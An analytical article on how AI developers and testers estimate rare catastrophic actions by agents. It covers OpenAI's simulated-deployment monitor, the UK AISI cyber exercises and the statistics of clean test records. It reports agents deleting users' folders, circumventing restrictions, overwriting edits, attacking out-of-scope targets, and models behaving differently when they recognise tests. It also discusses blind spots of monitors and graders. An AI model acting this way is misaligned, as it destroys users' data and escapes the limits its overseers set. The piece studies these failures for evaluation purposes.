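OpenAI also tests whether agents that operate a computer ask the user before taking risky actions. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for a general category. Scores in the general category have not improved as the models became more capable, staying between 0.91 and 0.94 for all seven models listed, starting with GPT-5.2. Thezvi remarks that an employee who checked only 93% of the time before risky actions would not inspire confidence.

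### How deployment simulation works

To simulate coding agents, OpenAI uses its employees' sessions with GPT-5.5 and a late test version of Sol. It cuts each session off partway through and has both GPT-5.5 and Sol continue from there. Both models get the same requests and files, so differences in their rates can't come from differences in the work people gave them.

In the continued sessions, another model simulates the tools, because real commands would change the systems they run on. This model has a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier commands and their results, read-only connections to outside services, and the original session. If the agent deletes a folder, the model generates the response that the real system would probably have given.

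To check how realistic the simulations were, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable, so it did only slightly better than guessing.

A monitor model then labels the last turn of each simulated session with a type of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. It bases these labels on the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes before it acts.

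OpenAI can check its simulations of ChatGPT conversations by comparing GPT-5.5's simulated behaviour with what the model actually did. The simulated rates of misaligned behaviour, such as fabricating facts or misreporting finished work, were too high or too low by a median factor of 1.5. OpenAI says some of these errors were too large to be noise. The card's text gives no corresponding figure for coding sessions, which are harder to simulate. These errors matter less when OpenAI compares two simulated models, because an unrealistic simulation may distort both rates in the same direction.

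### What severity level 3 includes

OpenAI defines level 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Its examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems and uploading potentially sensitive data to unapproved services. Level 4 applies only to behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has seen level 4 behaviour only in artificial tests of the monitor, never in Sol's work.

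These levels don't measure the size of the loss. An agent that carelessly erased a company's only database would reach level 3 at most, because it had no broader plan. An agent that uploaded a few lines of code to an unapproved service could reach the same level, even if nobody ever looked at the code. The level 3 rate can't serve as a catastrophic-action rate because it includes many actions that do little damage. A developer would need a separate scale for damage to identify the catastrophic ones.

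The rate may also leave out some of the most damaging accidents. A monitor that looks for misalignment in an agent's reasoning may find none when the agent mistypes a path. thezvi objects that this method works only if the reasoning looks guilty. OpenAI counts carelessness with destructive commands, so the monitor should catch some accidents. But it could easily miss deletions like those after Sol's release, when the agent deleted users' home folders, apparently believing it was removing a temporary folder.

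### The increase from GPT-5.5 to Sol

OpenAI found that Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though it says the absolute rates remained low. The card shows the rates only in a bar chart. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the longest bar as 0.00251, or about 1 in 400 coding tasks. thezvi reads this bar as the rate at which Sol circumvented restrictions, and argues that 1 in 400 is not low for actions users would strongly object to.

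Press reports have also given figures of 0.003% and 0.019%, which don't appear in the card's text either. They are much lower than 0.25%, so they may describe a rarer category in the same chart, such as destructive actions. If they are the rates for GPT-5.5 and Sol in one category, the rate rose about sixfold. But even 100,000 simulated sessions per model would yield only about 3 and 19 cases, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to more than thirtyfold. The card's text gives neither the number of sessions nor a margin of error.

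Transformer describes the 0.25% as a share of coding tasks, but the monitor labels only the final turn of each simulated session, so the figure is a rate per turn. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. If a typical task takes five turns and each carries the same risk, 0.25% per turn would be about 1.2% per task.

Sol may also look worse than it is because its misbehaviour is easier to detect. In a separate set of tests, a monitor that could read only the chain of thought was much better at recognizing destructive actions by Sol than by GPT-5.5. Sol described its planned deletions more explicitly, which OpenAI notes doesn't necessarily mean it deleted more. If both models misbehaved in 0.2% of turns, and the monitor caught half of GPT-5.5's cases but 80% of Sol's, the measured rates would be 0.10% and 0.16%, an apparent increase of 60% with no change in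 behaviour.

False alarms, by contrast, make the relative difference between two rates look smaller. If a monitor catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns, a true rate of 0.1% is measured as 0.18%. If the true rate doubles, the measured rate rises to only 0.26%, an increase of 44%. Without the monitor's error rates, nobody can tell whether the simulation overstates or understates the difference between the two models.

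But better detection probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Sol also did worse in the test with conflicting edits, where success depends on whether the user's data survives. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of Sol, although a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could have the same bias.

In simulated ChatGPT conversations, Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. It behaved worse in agentic coding, and OpenAI suspects that greater persistence was partly responsible. OpenAI's employees often use the highest reasoning settings, which let the model work longer on a problem. Outside users who choose lower settings might see a smaller increase in bad behavior, and OpenAI warns against treating its internal results as a direct measure of safety elsewhere.

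Sol was nonetheless clearly better at programming. According to SiliconANGLE, it scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 complex programming tasks, slightly more than Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Sol is the clearest published case of a more capable model with a higher measured rate of severe misbehaviour, but its new training and prompting may have caused the increase, rather than its greater capability.

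### GPT-6 Astra

The rate fell again with OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. If Sol's rate was still 0.25%, Sol would have received about 135 flags and Astra about 68, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout Astra's training, from the data in its first stage to how its behaviour was graded later.

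OpenAI also tested Astra in realistic browsing and office environments and says it was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorized transactions.

The largest improvement came in a staged test that OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. The test measures whether a model will go beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and Astra in none.

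A test modelled on a known failure may make the next model look better than it is, because developers can train against that failure even if they never train on the test itself. thezvi raised a related worry about OpenAI's test of factual errors, which draws on conversations where earlier models made mistakes. A new model can score better on these examples simply because it makes different mistakes.

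### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, as thezvi complains, so their system cards don't show whether Sol's 83% is better or worse than a Claude model would score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization, tests different developers' models on the same cyberattack exercises, in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of hidden text.

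In one set of these exercises, the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8% of runs, though with so few runs the underlying rate could be from about 4% to 15%. Counting actions instead of runs gives 16 per 100 runs, because the runs with unsanctioned actions had about two each on average.

According to OpenAI's account of AISI tests that involved its models, the instructions identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of bounds. AISI also gave the agents live internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network.

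AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, and it considers this a possible contributing cause. A human tester would probably have understood that permission to attack a simulated network did not extend to anything outside it. This ambiguity makes the agents' behaviour easier to excuse, but it also makes the result more relevant to ordinary work, because users routinely leave such limits unstated.

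In September 2026, AISI published results from a full simulation that put no real system at risk. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and OpenAI's classifiers were off. The percentages match 14 and 3 runs out of 48, or multiples of those numbers. Even with 48 runs per model, chance would rarely produce such a large gap.

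This appears to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra never went beyond its authorized target. One possible explanation is that AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. If both models tried to attack out-of-scope targets in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeded in a fifth of its attempts and Astra in nearly all, their measured rates would be about 6% and 29%. The share of runs with an attempt, successful or not, would help distinguish greater skill from greater willingness.

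The model version may matter too, since OpenAI could have improved Astra between AISI's tests and its release. Astra may also have learned to respect boundaries in situations like the one at Hugging Face but not in others. In any of these cases, a 0% rate in one staged test is weak evidence about the rate in another, even when both measure whether the model leaves its authorized scope.

### Why the rates differ so much

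The published rates for Sol alone range from a fraction of a percent to almost half.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the test counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult or impossible tasks (OpenAI) | Going beyond the authorized target | 48% |
| Conflicting edits (OpenAI) | Overwriting planted changes or data | 17% |
| Simulated cyberattack exercises (AISI) | Completed attacks on out-of-scope targets | 6.3% |
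| Deployment simulation (OpenAI, as read by Transformer) | The most common kind of level 3 action | 0.25% |

The highest rate is almost 200 times the lowest, partly because the tests count different actions, but probably mainly because they differ in how often the agent faces a situation that could lead it to misbehave. The rate of one kind of misbehaviour is *q* × *v*, where *q* is the share of runs that contain the relevant situation and *v* is the chance that the agent misbehaves in it. In a staged test, every run contains the situation, so *q* is 1 and the measured rate is *v*. In ordinary work, *q* may be tiny. If conflicting edits come up in 1 of 200 sessions, an agent that overwrites them 17% of the time will do so in about 1 of 1,200 sessions.

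The GPT-5.6 card allows a more direct comparison for a different kind of misbehaviour, sexual content that violates OpenAI's rules. Sol produced such content on 5.2% of deliberately difficult prompts and in 0.07% of simulated everyday conversations. The rate was therefore about 75 times as high on the difficult prompts.

The two methods also gave opposite trends. GPT-5.5 had produced forbidden sexual content for 5.6% of the difficult prompts, so Sol looked slightly better. In the simulation, Sol's rate was 40% higher than GPT-5.5's rate of 0.05%. OpenAI considered this increase statistically significant, but it tested many categories at a lenient threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the increase could be due to chance. The difficult prompts came from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and a model can improve on those while getting worse on the far more common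 easy ones.

Staged tests are still the most efficient way to check whether training has changed a particular behaviour. If an agent overwrites edits in 20% of runs and a new version does so in 10%, a few hundred runs are enough to detect the difference. A deployment simulation would need far more sessions to detect the same improvement, because few of them contain conflicting edits, but it can reveal problems that the test designers didn't anticipate.

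A simulation also gives each model the same work, which makes the comparison between models fair but may hide changes in how people use them. Suppose a new model is half as likely to misbehave in any risky situation, and its users respond by giving it longer tasks and wider permissions, so that it meets three times as many such situations. Its rate in actual use would rise by 50%, but a simulation based on earlier sessions would show the rate falling by half.

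Monitoring actual use captures such changes, but it can't easily separate them from changes in the model, because people may give each new model different work. It also depends on somebody noticing the damage. OpenAI can run a monitor over its own employees' sessions, but a developer that learns about accidents from users' complaints will miss those that nobody reports. After Sol deleted users' home folders, OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare, but calculating a rate requires the number of deletions and the number of sessions.

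## What a test record without a catastrophe shows

In a test, unlike in public use, the developer knows how many runs there were and can check for damage after each one. Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without a catastrophe. If *c* were 1%, the chance of such a record would be about 5%. If *c* were 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 74%. The record is therefore good evidence against a rate of 1% but very weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000.

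### The rule of three

If runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *c*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *c* that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value, called the 95% upper bound, solves (1 − *c*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *c*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *c*, ln(1 − *c*) ≈ −*c*, so the upper bound after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

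The last column of the table assumes half-hour runs, with up to 1,000 running at once.

| Upper bound on *c* | Clean runs needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 2 months |

The 95% means that the method would wrongly pass an agent with *c* above the bound at most 5% of the time, not that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

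A few hundred runs are enough to estimate *s*. If an agent succeeds in 270 of 300 runs, its true success rate is probably within about 3.4 percentage points of 90%. If none of those 300 runs ends in catastrophe, *c* is probably below about 1%. At a firm that starts 10,000 runs a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 catastrophes a day. If none of the 54,000 tasks in OpenAI's simulation of Astra had ended in catastrophe, the upper bound on *c* would have been about 1 in 18,000.

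An agent has to be much safer than the bound to have a good chance of passing. If *c* is 1 in 20,000, half the rate the developer wants to rule out, the agent has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a catastrophe. If *c* is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A single catastrophe in 30,000 runs raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the developer would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second catastrophe, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

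### Comparing two versions

It takes far more runs to find out whether a change has made an agent safer. Suppose the old version has a *c* of 1 in 10,000 and the new version half that. A conventional test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its power). Each version then needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)] / (*c*₁ − *c*₂)²

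runs, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for 5% significance and 80% power. The result is about 470,000 runs per version, in which the old version would cause about 47 catastrophes and the new one about 24. By the same formula, a fall in the task failure rate from 10% to 5% takes only about 430 runs per version to detect.

A developer could therefore easily release a more dangerous version without noticing. Suppose an old version has a catastrophe rate *c* of 1 in 10,000 runs and a new version has twice that rate. If each were tested on 30,000 runs, the old version would cause three catastrophes on average and the new one six. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. Testers need fewer runs if they can make catastrophes artificially common.

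### Aircraft and cars

Aircraft software engineers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail in at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testing one copy until it fails would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

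They also examined whether developers could extrapolate from earlier progress. In one experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target once they had removed 23 bugs. But each successive bug causes failures less often, so finding the 23rd would take an average of 340,000 years.

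Cars have a less demanding target, but road tests are slow. *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock's report for the research organization RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula behind the rule of three, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To show with 80% power that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the same fleet would need about 500 years to cover the required 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known exactly in this calculation, and they point out that allowing for uncertainty in it would require more miles.

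Agents are easier to test than cars or aircraft. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but that testers can run quickly. A system that handles one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if testers could feed it ten inputs a second. Similarly, if an agent closes a firm's accounts once a month, a developer can run 30,000 simulated closings in a day. But Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

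Most firms also need much less reliability from an agent than airlines need from flight software. For half-hour runs, Butler and Finelli would classify a *c* of 1 in 10,000 as moderate reliability. A large developer can carry out the 30,000 runs needed to demonstrate it. Testing becomes difficult again when a firm uses agents on a large scale. A firm that starts 10,000 runs a day and accepts one catastrophe in ten years needs a *c* of about 1 in 37 million, and demonstrating that would take about 110 million runs without a catastrophe.

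### What a prior adds

The rule of three uses only the results of the test runs. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the evaluator believed about *c* before the test, and updates it with those results. It can therefore support the claim that *c* has a 95% probability of being below 1 in 10,000, which the rule of three cannot.

An evaluator with no prior opinion of a system learns little from a test record without a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that after a period without failures, this evaluator should give the system only an even chance of completing another period of the same length without one. After 30,000 runs without a catastrophe, the evaluator should therefore put the chance of a catastrophe in the next 30,000 at 50%.

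In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, an informative prior counts as *b* clean runs that nobody carried out, so the upper bound after *n* real clean runs is 3/(*b* + *n*). If an evaluator's prior counts as 270,000 clean runs, 30,000 real ones bring the bound to 1 in 100,000, but nine-tenths of the evidence for that bound is the evaluator's opinion.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evaluators could usually justify such strong opinions. One possible justification is the developer's earlier success. If the developer's last *n* products all met their safety target, and the evaluator had no opinion beforehand, the next product has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of meeting it too. For a developer with eight safe models, this is 90%. Even that figure holds only if the ninth model resembles the others and somebody has established that those eight were safe.

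Conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer assumptions about the prior. Researchers developed it for software such as nuclear protection systems and later applied it to autonomous vehicles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which evaluators rarely know. In the conservative method, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes it, the evaluator states only a few beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable result.

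For example, an evaluator might be 90% sure before the test that *c* is at most 1 in 100,000, and want to be 95% sure afterwards that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable agent is most likely to pass. Under this prior, the evaluator needs about 8,300 clean runs. The table shows how this number depends on the initial belief.

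| Initial confidence that *c* is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount. The last row shows the danger in this, since an evaluator who starts out confident enough needs no tests at all. If an evaluator claims 90% confidence when the evidence justifies only 50%, then after 8,300 clean runs they will claim 95% when only 68% is justified. The method protects against an arbitrary choice of prior, but not against overconfidence in the starting beliefs.

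### Testing a catastrophe in stages

Testers can sometimes learn more from clean runs by testing the stages of a catastrophe separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, an October 2026 preprint by Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, analyses this approach for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether an agent could set up its own infrastructure. Evaluators divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. They prepare a starting state just before each milestone and let the agent attempt it several times. If the agent fails every attempt, the result is a "clean sheet".

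One of their examples has four milestones and ten failed attempts at each. If the agent has the same chance *p* of passing each milestone, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. This falls to 2.5% when *p* is 8.8%, so at 97.5% confidence *p* is at most 8.8%. The chance of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Establishing the same bound directly would take about 61,000 failed attempts at the whole task.

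In real use, an agent may make many attempts, and the risk depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. Such a streak could begin at *B* − 3 places among *B* attempts at single milestones, so the risk is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.088⁴. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the same test record without a catastrophe keeps the risk below 1% for only 10 attempts.

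The gap grows with the number of attempts. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed test attempts if the agent always starts over, and about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

Some accidental catastrophes also have stages. At PocketOS, the agent had to look for another credential, use the one it found, and delete the volume. If it had saved the token to a file, a later run could have started from there, which is the less favourable case. But when one mistyped command can destroy everything, there is only one milestone, so the method has no advantage over the rule of three. The method also requires agents to fail to complete the intermediate stages. If an agent uses an unrelated token in three of ten tests, the bound for a clean sheet no longer applies.

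The method also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or reach the same result by another route, and that its chance of passing a milestone in real use is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test doesn't check the second assumption. They give the example of a hidden cause that affects every attempt. Suppose an agent ignores its rules throughout one project in ten and obeys them in the rest. When tested on one milestone at a time, it passes 10% of the time, so multiplication gives a 1% chance of passing two. But it actually passes both in 10% of projects.

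### Tests unlike real use

A test record without a catastrophe supports an upper bound on the catastrophe rate only for the kinds of work that the tests represent. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that no method existed for converting a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

Suppose one in 100 real runs involves a folder with links to live files, and the agent deletes those files in one in 100 of those runs. Then *c* is at least 1 in 10,000. If no test folder contains links, the agent could complete 3 million clean runs, and the rule of three would put *c* below 1 in a million. More of the same tests would tighten this false bound, but 300 tests with linked folders would probably reveal the problem.

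Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, so even realistic tasks may give a misleading record.

### Runs that share a cause

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but a record of 30,000 runs may consist of 100 tasks that the agent attempted 300 times each. Suppose that on one task in 1,000, the agent deletes the wrong folder every time. There is a 90% chance that the 100 tasks include none of these, in which case repeating them will never reveal the failure. For this sort of failure, the 30,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 100 independent runs, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.01%.

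Failures can also come in clusters, for example if a faulty setting stays on a test machine until somebody corrects it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this with a second unknown, the chance that a run fails if the previous one failed. If this chance is 90%, the average cluster contains ten failures, so new clusters begin a tenth as often as failures occur. A tester would then need about 300,000 clean runs, instead of 30,000, to bound *c* at 1 in 10,000.

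Testers can't tell from a clean record whether failures come in clusters. They can reduce this problem by using many different tasks and restoring the whole environment before each run.

### A changed model or tool

A clean record can go out of date when the developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount. They conclude that high confidence in a fix seems to require running the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. A test of 3 million half-hour runs takes two months even with 1,000 running at once, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

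*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes conservative Bayesian methods that apply some of the evidence gathered before a change to the changed system. One of these, by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, assumes that the change was an improvement. That may be reasonable for a small correction to a vehicle's software, but it is harder to defend for a new language model. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overwrote users' edits more often than its predecessor. The paper also describes staged deployment, in which a developer limits use at first and expands it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. This evidence can cover far more runs than a test.

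Repeatedly fixing and retesting an agent can also produce a clean record by luck. Suppose a developer runs a 30,000-run test, finds a catastrophe, changes the agent and starts again. If none of the changes helps and *c* stays at 1 in 10,000, each test still has a 5% chance of recording no catastrophe. After 14 tests, the chance that at least one was clean is 51%. A developer who publishes only the final test would report a bound that the whole series doesn't support.

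### A grader that errs

No person can read 3 million transcripts closely, so a grader, which is a program or another model, usually has to check each run for catastrophic actions. Suppose the catastrophe rate *c* is 1 in 100,000 runs and the grader raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 harmless runs. A million runs will then produce about 10 catastrophes and 1,000 false alarms. Even if the grader catches every catastrophe, about 99% of its flags will be false. A developer who counted every flag as a catastrophe would estimate *c* at about 1 in 1,000, which is about a hundred times too high.

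People can correct this by reviewing the flagged runs. At ten minutes each, 1,010 flags take about 170 hours.

Missed catastrophes are harder to correct for, because nobody reviews the runs that the grader passes. If the grader misses a share *m* of catastrophes, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n*(1 − *m*)), so a grader that misses half doubles the number of clean runs needed. This correction requires knowing *m*, and real catastrophes are too rare to measure it. Staged catastrophes can provide an estimate, though the grader may do worse on kinds of damage that nobody thought to stage.

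In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their original paper and write that better computers now let developers simulate very extensive testing, so doubts about the software that runs the tests and judges the results matter more. They also reject the idea that the original paper set a fixed numerical limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence that developers can collect about it.

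Which harmful actions a test can detect depends heavily on how the agent's runs are graded. A program that compares every file before and after a run will detect a deletion, but detecting that the agent sent a customer list to a stranger requires a record of network traffic.

Any remaining doubt about the grader limits how far more clean runs can lower the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the grader can't detect a kind of catastrophe that occurs in 1% of runs. The chance that the next run is catastrophic is then at least 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. Another million runs graded as clean wouldn't reduce it, because a grader that can't detect the catastrophe would pass them whether or not it occurred.

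## Estimating events too rare to observe in tests

Showing that the catastrophic-action rate, *c*, is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million runs without a catastrophic action. A tester needs far fewer runs if they alter the agent so that catastrophes become common, then correct the estimate for the alteration. Engineers have long used related methods to estimate the failure rates of structures, and researchers are now adapting these methods to language models.

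A tester who searches for requests that make an agent delete a database may soon find one without learning how often this happens in ordinary work. The search may also miss dangerous requests, because there are too many possible inputs to check. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore calls for ways to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without first finding inputs that cause it.

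*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton with formalizing the problem for language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), they considered a model that always writes its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) and estimated how often it would write one particular token across random inputs. Most later work instead keeps the request fixed. Language models usually pick each token at random according to probabilities they calculate, so the same request can go well 9,999 times and badly once.

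### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare event by sampling from an altered model in which it is common. The tester draws *N* runs from the altered model and picks out the catastrophic ones. Each of these gets a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by *N*:

estimate of *c* = (1/*N*) × Σ *p*(*y*ᵢ) / *g*(*y*ᵢ)

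Here *y*ᵢ is a catastrophic run, *p* is its probability under the original model, and *g* is its probability under the altered model.

Suppose an agent that cleans up servers can destroy a database by deleting either the wrong folder or the wrong cloud volume. One or the other happens in 1 of 10,000 runs. The table compares two ways of changing the agent.

| | Original agent | Altered agent A | Altered agent B |
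|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the wrong folder | 0.001% | 5% | 50% |
| Deletes the wrong volume | 0.009% | 45% | 0.001% |
| Weight of a wrong folder | – | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Weight of a wrong volume | – | 0.0002 | 9 |

In 1,000 runs, agent A causes about 500 catastrophes, each with a weight of 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives the original agent's correct catastrophe rate, 1 in 10,000. The original agent itself would probably have caused no catastrophes in 1,000 runs.

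Agent B also causes about 500 catastrophes, but in 99 of 100 such tests they all involve wrong folders. The estimate is then 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. In the remaining test, one catastrophe involves a wrong volume, and its weight of 9 raises the estimate to about 0.9%, which is 90 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every tester would get one that is far too low. They could not detect the error from their results, because all 500 catastrophes would have the same weight.

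This asymmetry is general. Weights are never negative and the estimates are correct on average, so at most a tenth of tests can give an estimate ten or more times too high, but there is no such limit on estimates that are too low. A high estimate is therefore better evidence of danger than a low estimate is of safety.

### Steering the activations

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the altered model by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They average the activations for safe examples and for unsafe ones, then subtract the safe average from the unsafe one. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely.

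If researchers alter the model too much, it writes harmful answers that the original would almost never give. They therefore mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the test requests.

Researchers tested five small, openly available models on 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

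With 1,000 answers per request from the altered models, the estimates mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000 answers. In tests of flattery and invented facts, the method needed a twentieth as many answers as direct sampling. Angell and colleagues report that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The tests can't establish how accurate the method is for much rarer events. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 answers, and the comparison left out requests with a direct count of zero. For one request to a model called Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion, which no direct count could confirm.

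The estimates also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Even a precise estimate for one request may therefore be a poor predictor of how the model will respond to a user who words the same request differently.

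### Changing the parameters

To calculate the difference in activations, Angell and colleagues need examples of the bad behaviour, which are hard to get if it almost never happens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a copy of the model, which changes its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. Training rewards the copy for a signal that tends to accompany the event and penalizes it for departing from the original model, with a larger penalty if the importance weights become too uneven. They then draw new texts from the trained copy and weight them as usual.

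Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were as simple as a particular token appearing in the next 10 to 50 tokens. They chose such events because they could check the answers. A model assigns every possible token a probability at each position, even if it doesn't write that token. Adding up these probabilities along ordinary texts, until the token first appears, gives an accurate reference value. Counting occurrences of a 1-in-a-billion event instead would take about 100 billion texts to get a standard error of 10%.

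The table shows how many texts GPT-2 needed for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference value. The last column also accounts for training the copy.

| Event | Probability | Texts, direct sampling | Texts, altered copy | Effect on computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token within 50 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,100 | About 950 times cheaper |
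| Three tokens in a set order within 10 | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times cheaper |
| Three tokens in any order within 10 | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times cheaper |
| Three common tokens in a set order within 10 | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times more expensive |

For single tokens in this range of probabilities, the savings were more than 800-fold at every text length and level of accuracy shown. They were much smaller for events involving three tokens, partly because those events were less rare. When the three tokens can appear in any order, the copy also has to cover every order. For the most common event, direct sampling took so little compute that training a copy wasn't worthwhile.

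Yang and colleagues cite the deletion of a production database as a reason for their work, but they didn't test any agents. They discuss what training signal might suit an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. Training could reward the copy for any delete command. The copy would then also attempt deletions without the necessary permissions, which wastes runs but doesn't bias the estimate.

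A signal that is too narrow is more dangerous. If it rewarded only deletions typed into a shell, the copy might learn to neglect deletions made through a cloud provider. It would then resemble agent B in the first table, and the penalty for departing from the original model could not restore the neglected deletions.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also makes rare texts more common, but without training a copy of the model. Its method repeatedly changes existing texts and favours changes that improve a score. When Yang and colleagues tested this method with 1.38 times as much computing as their own, it found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

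### Reversing a safety fine-tune

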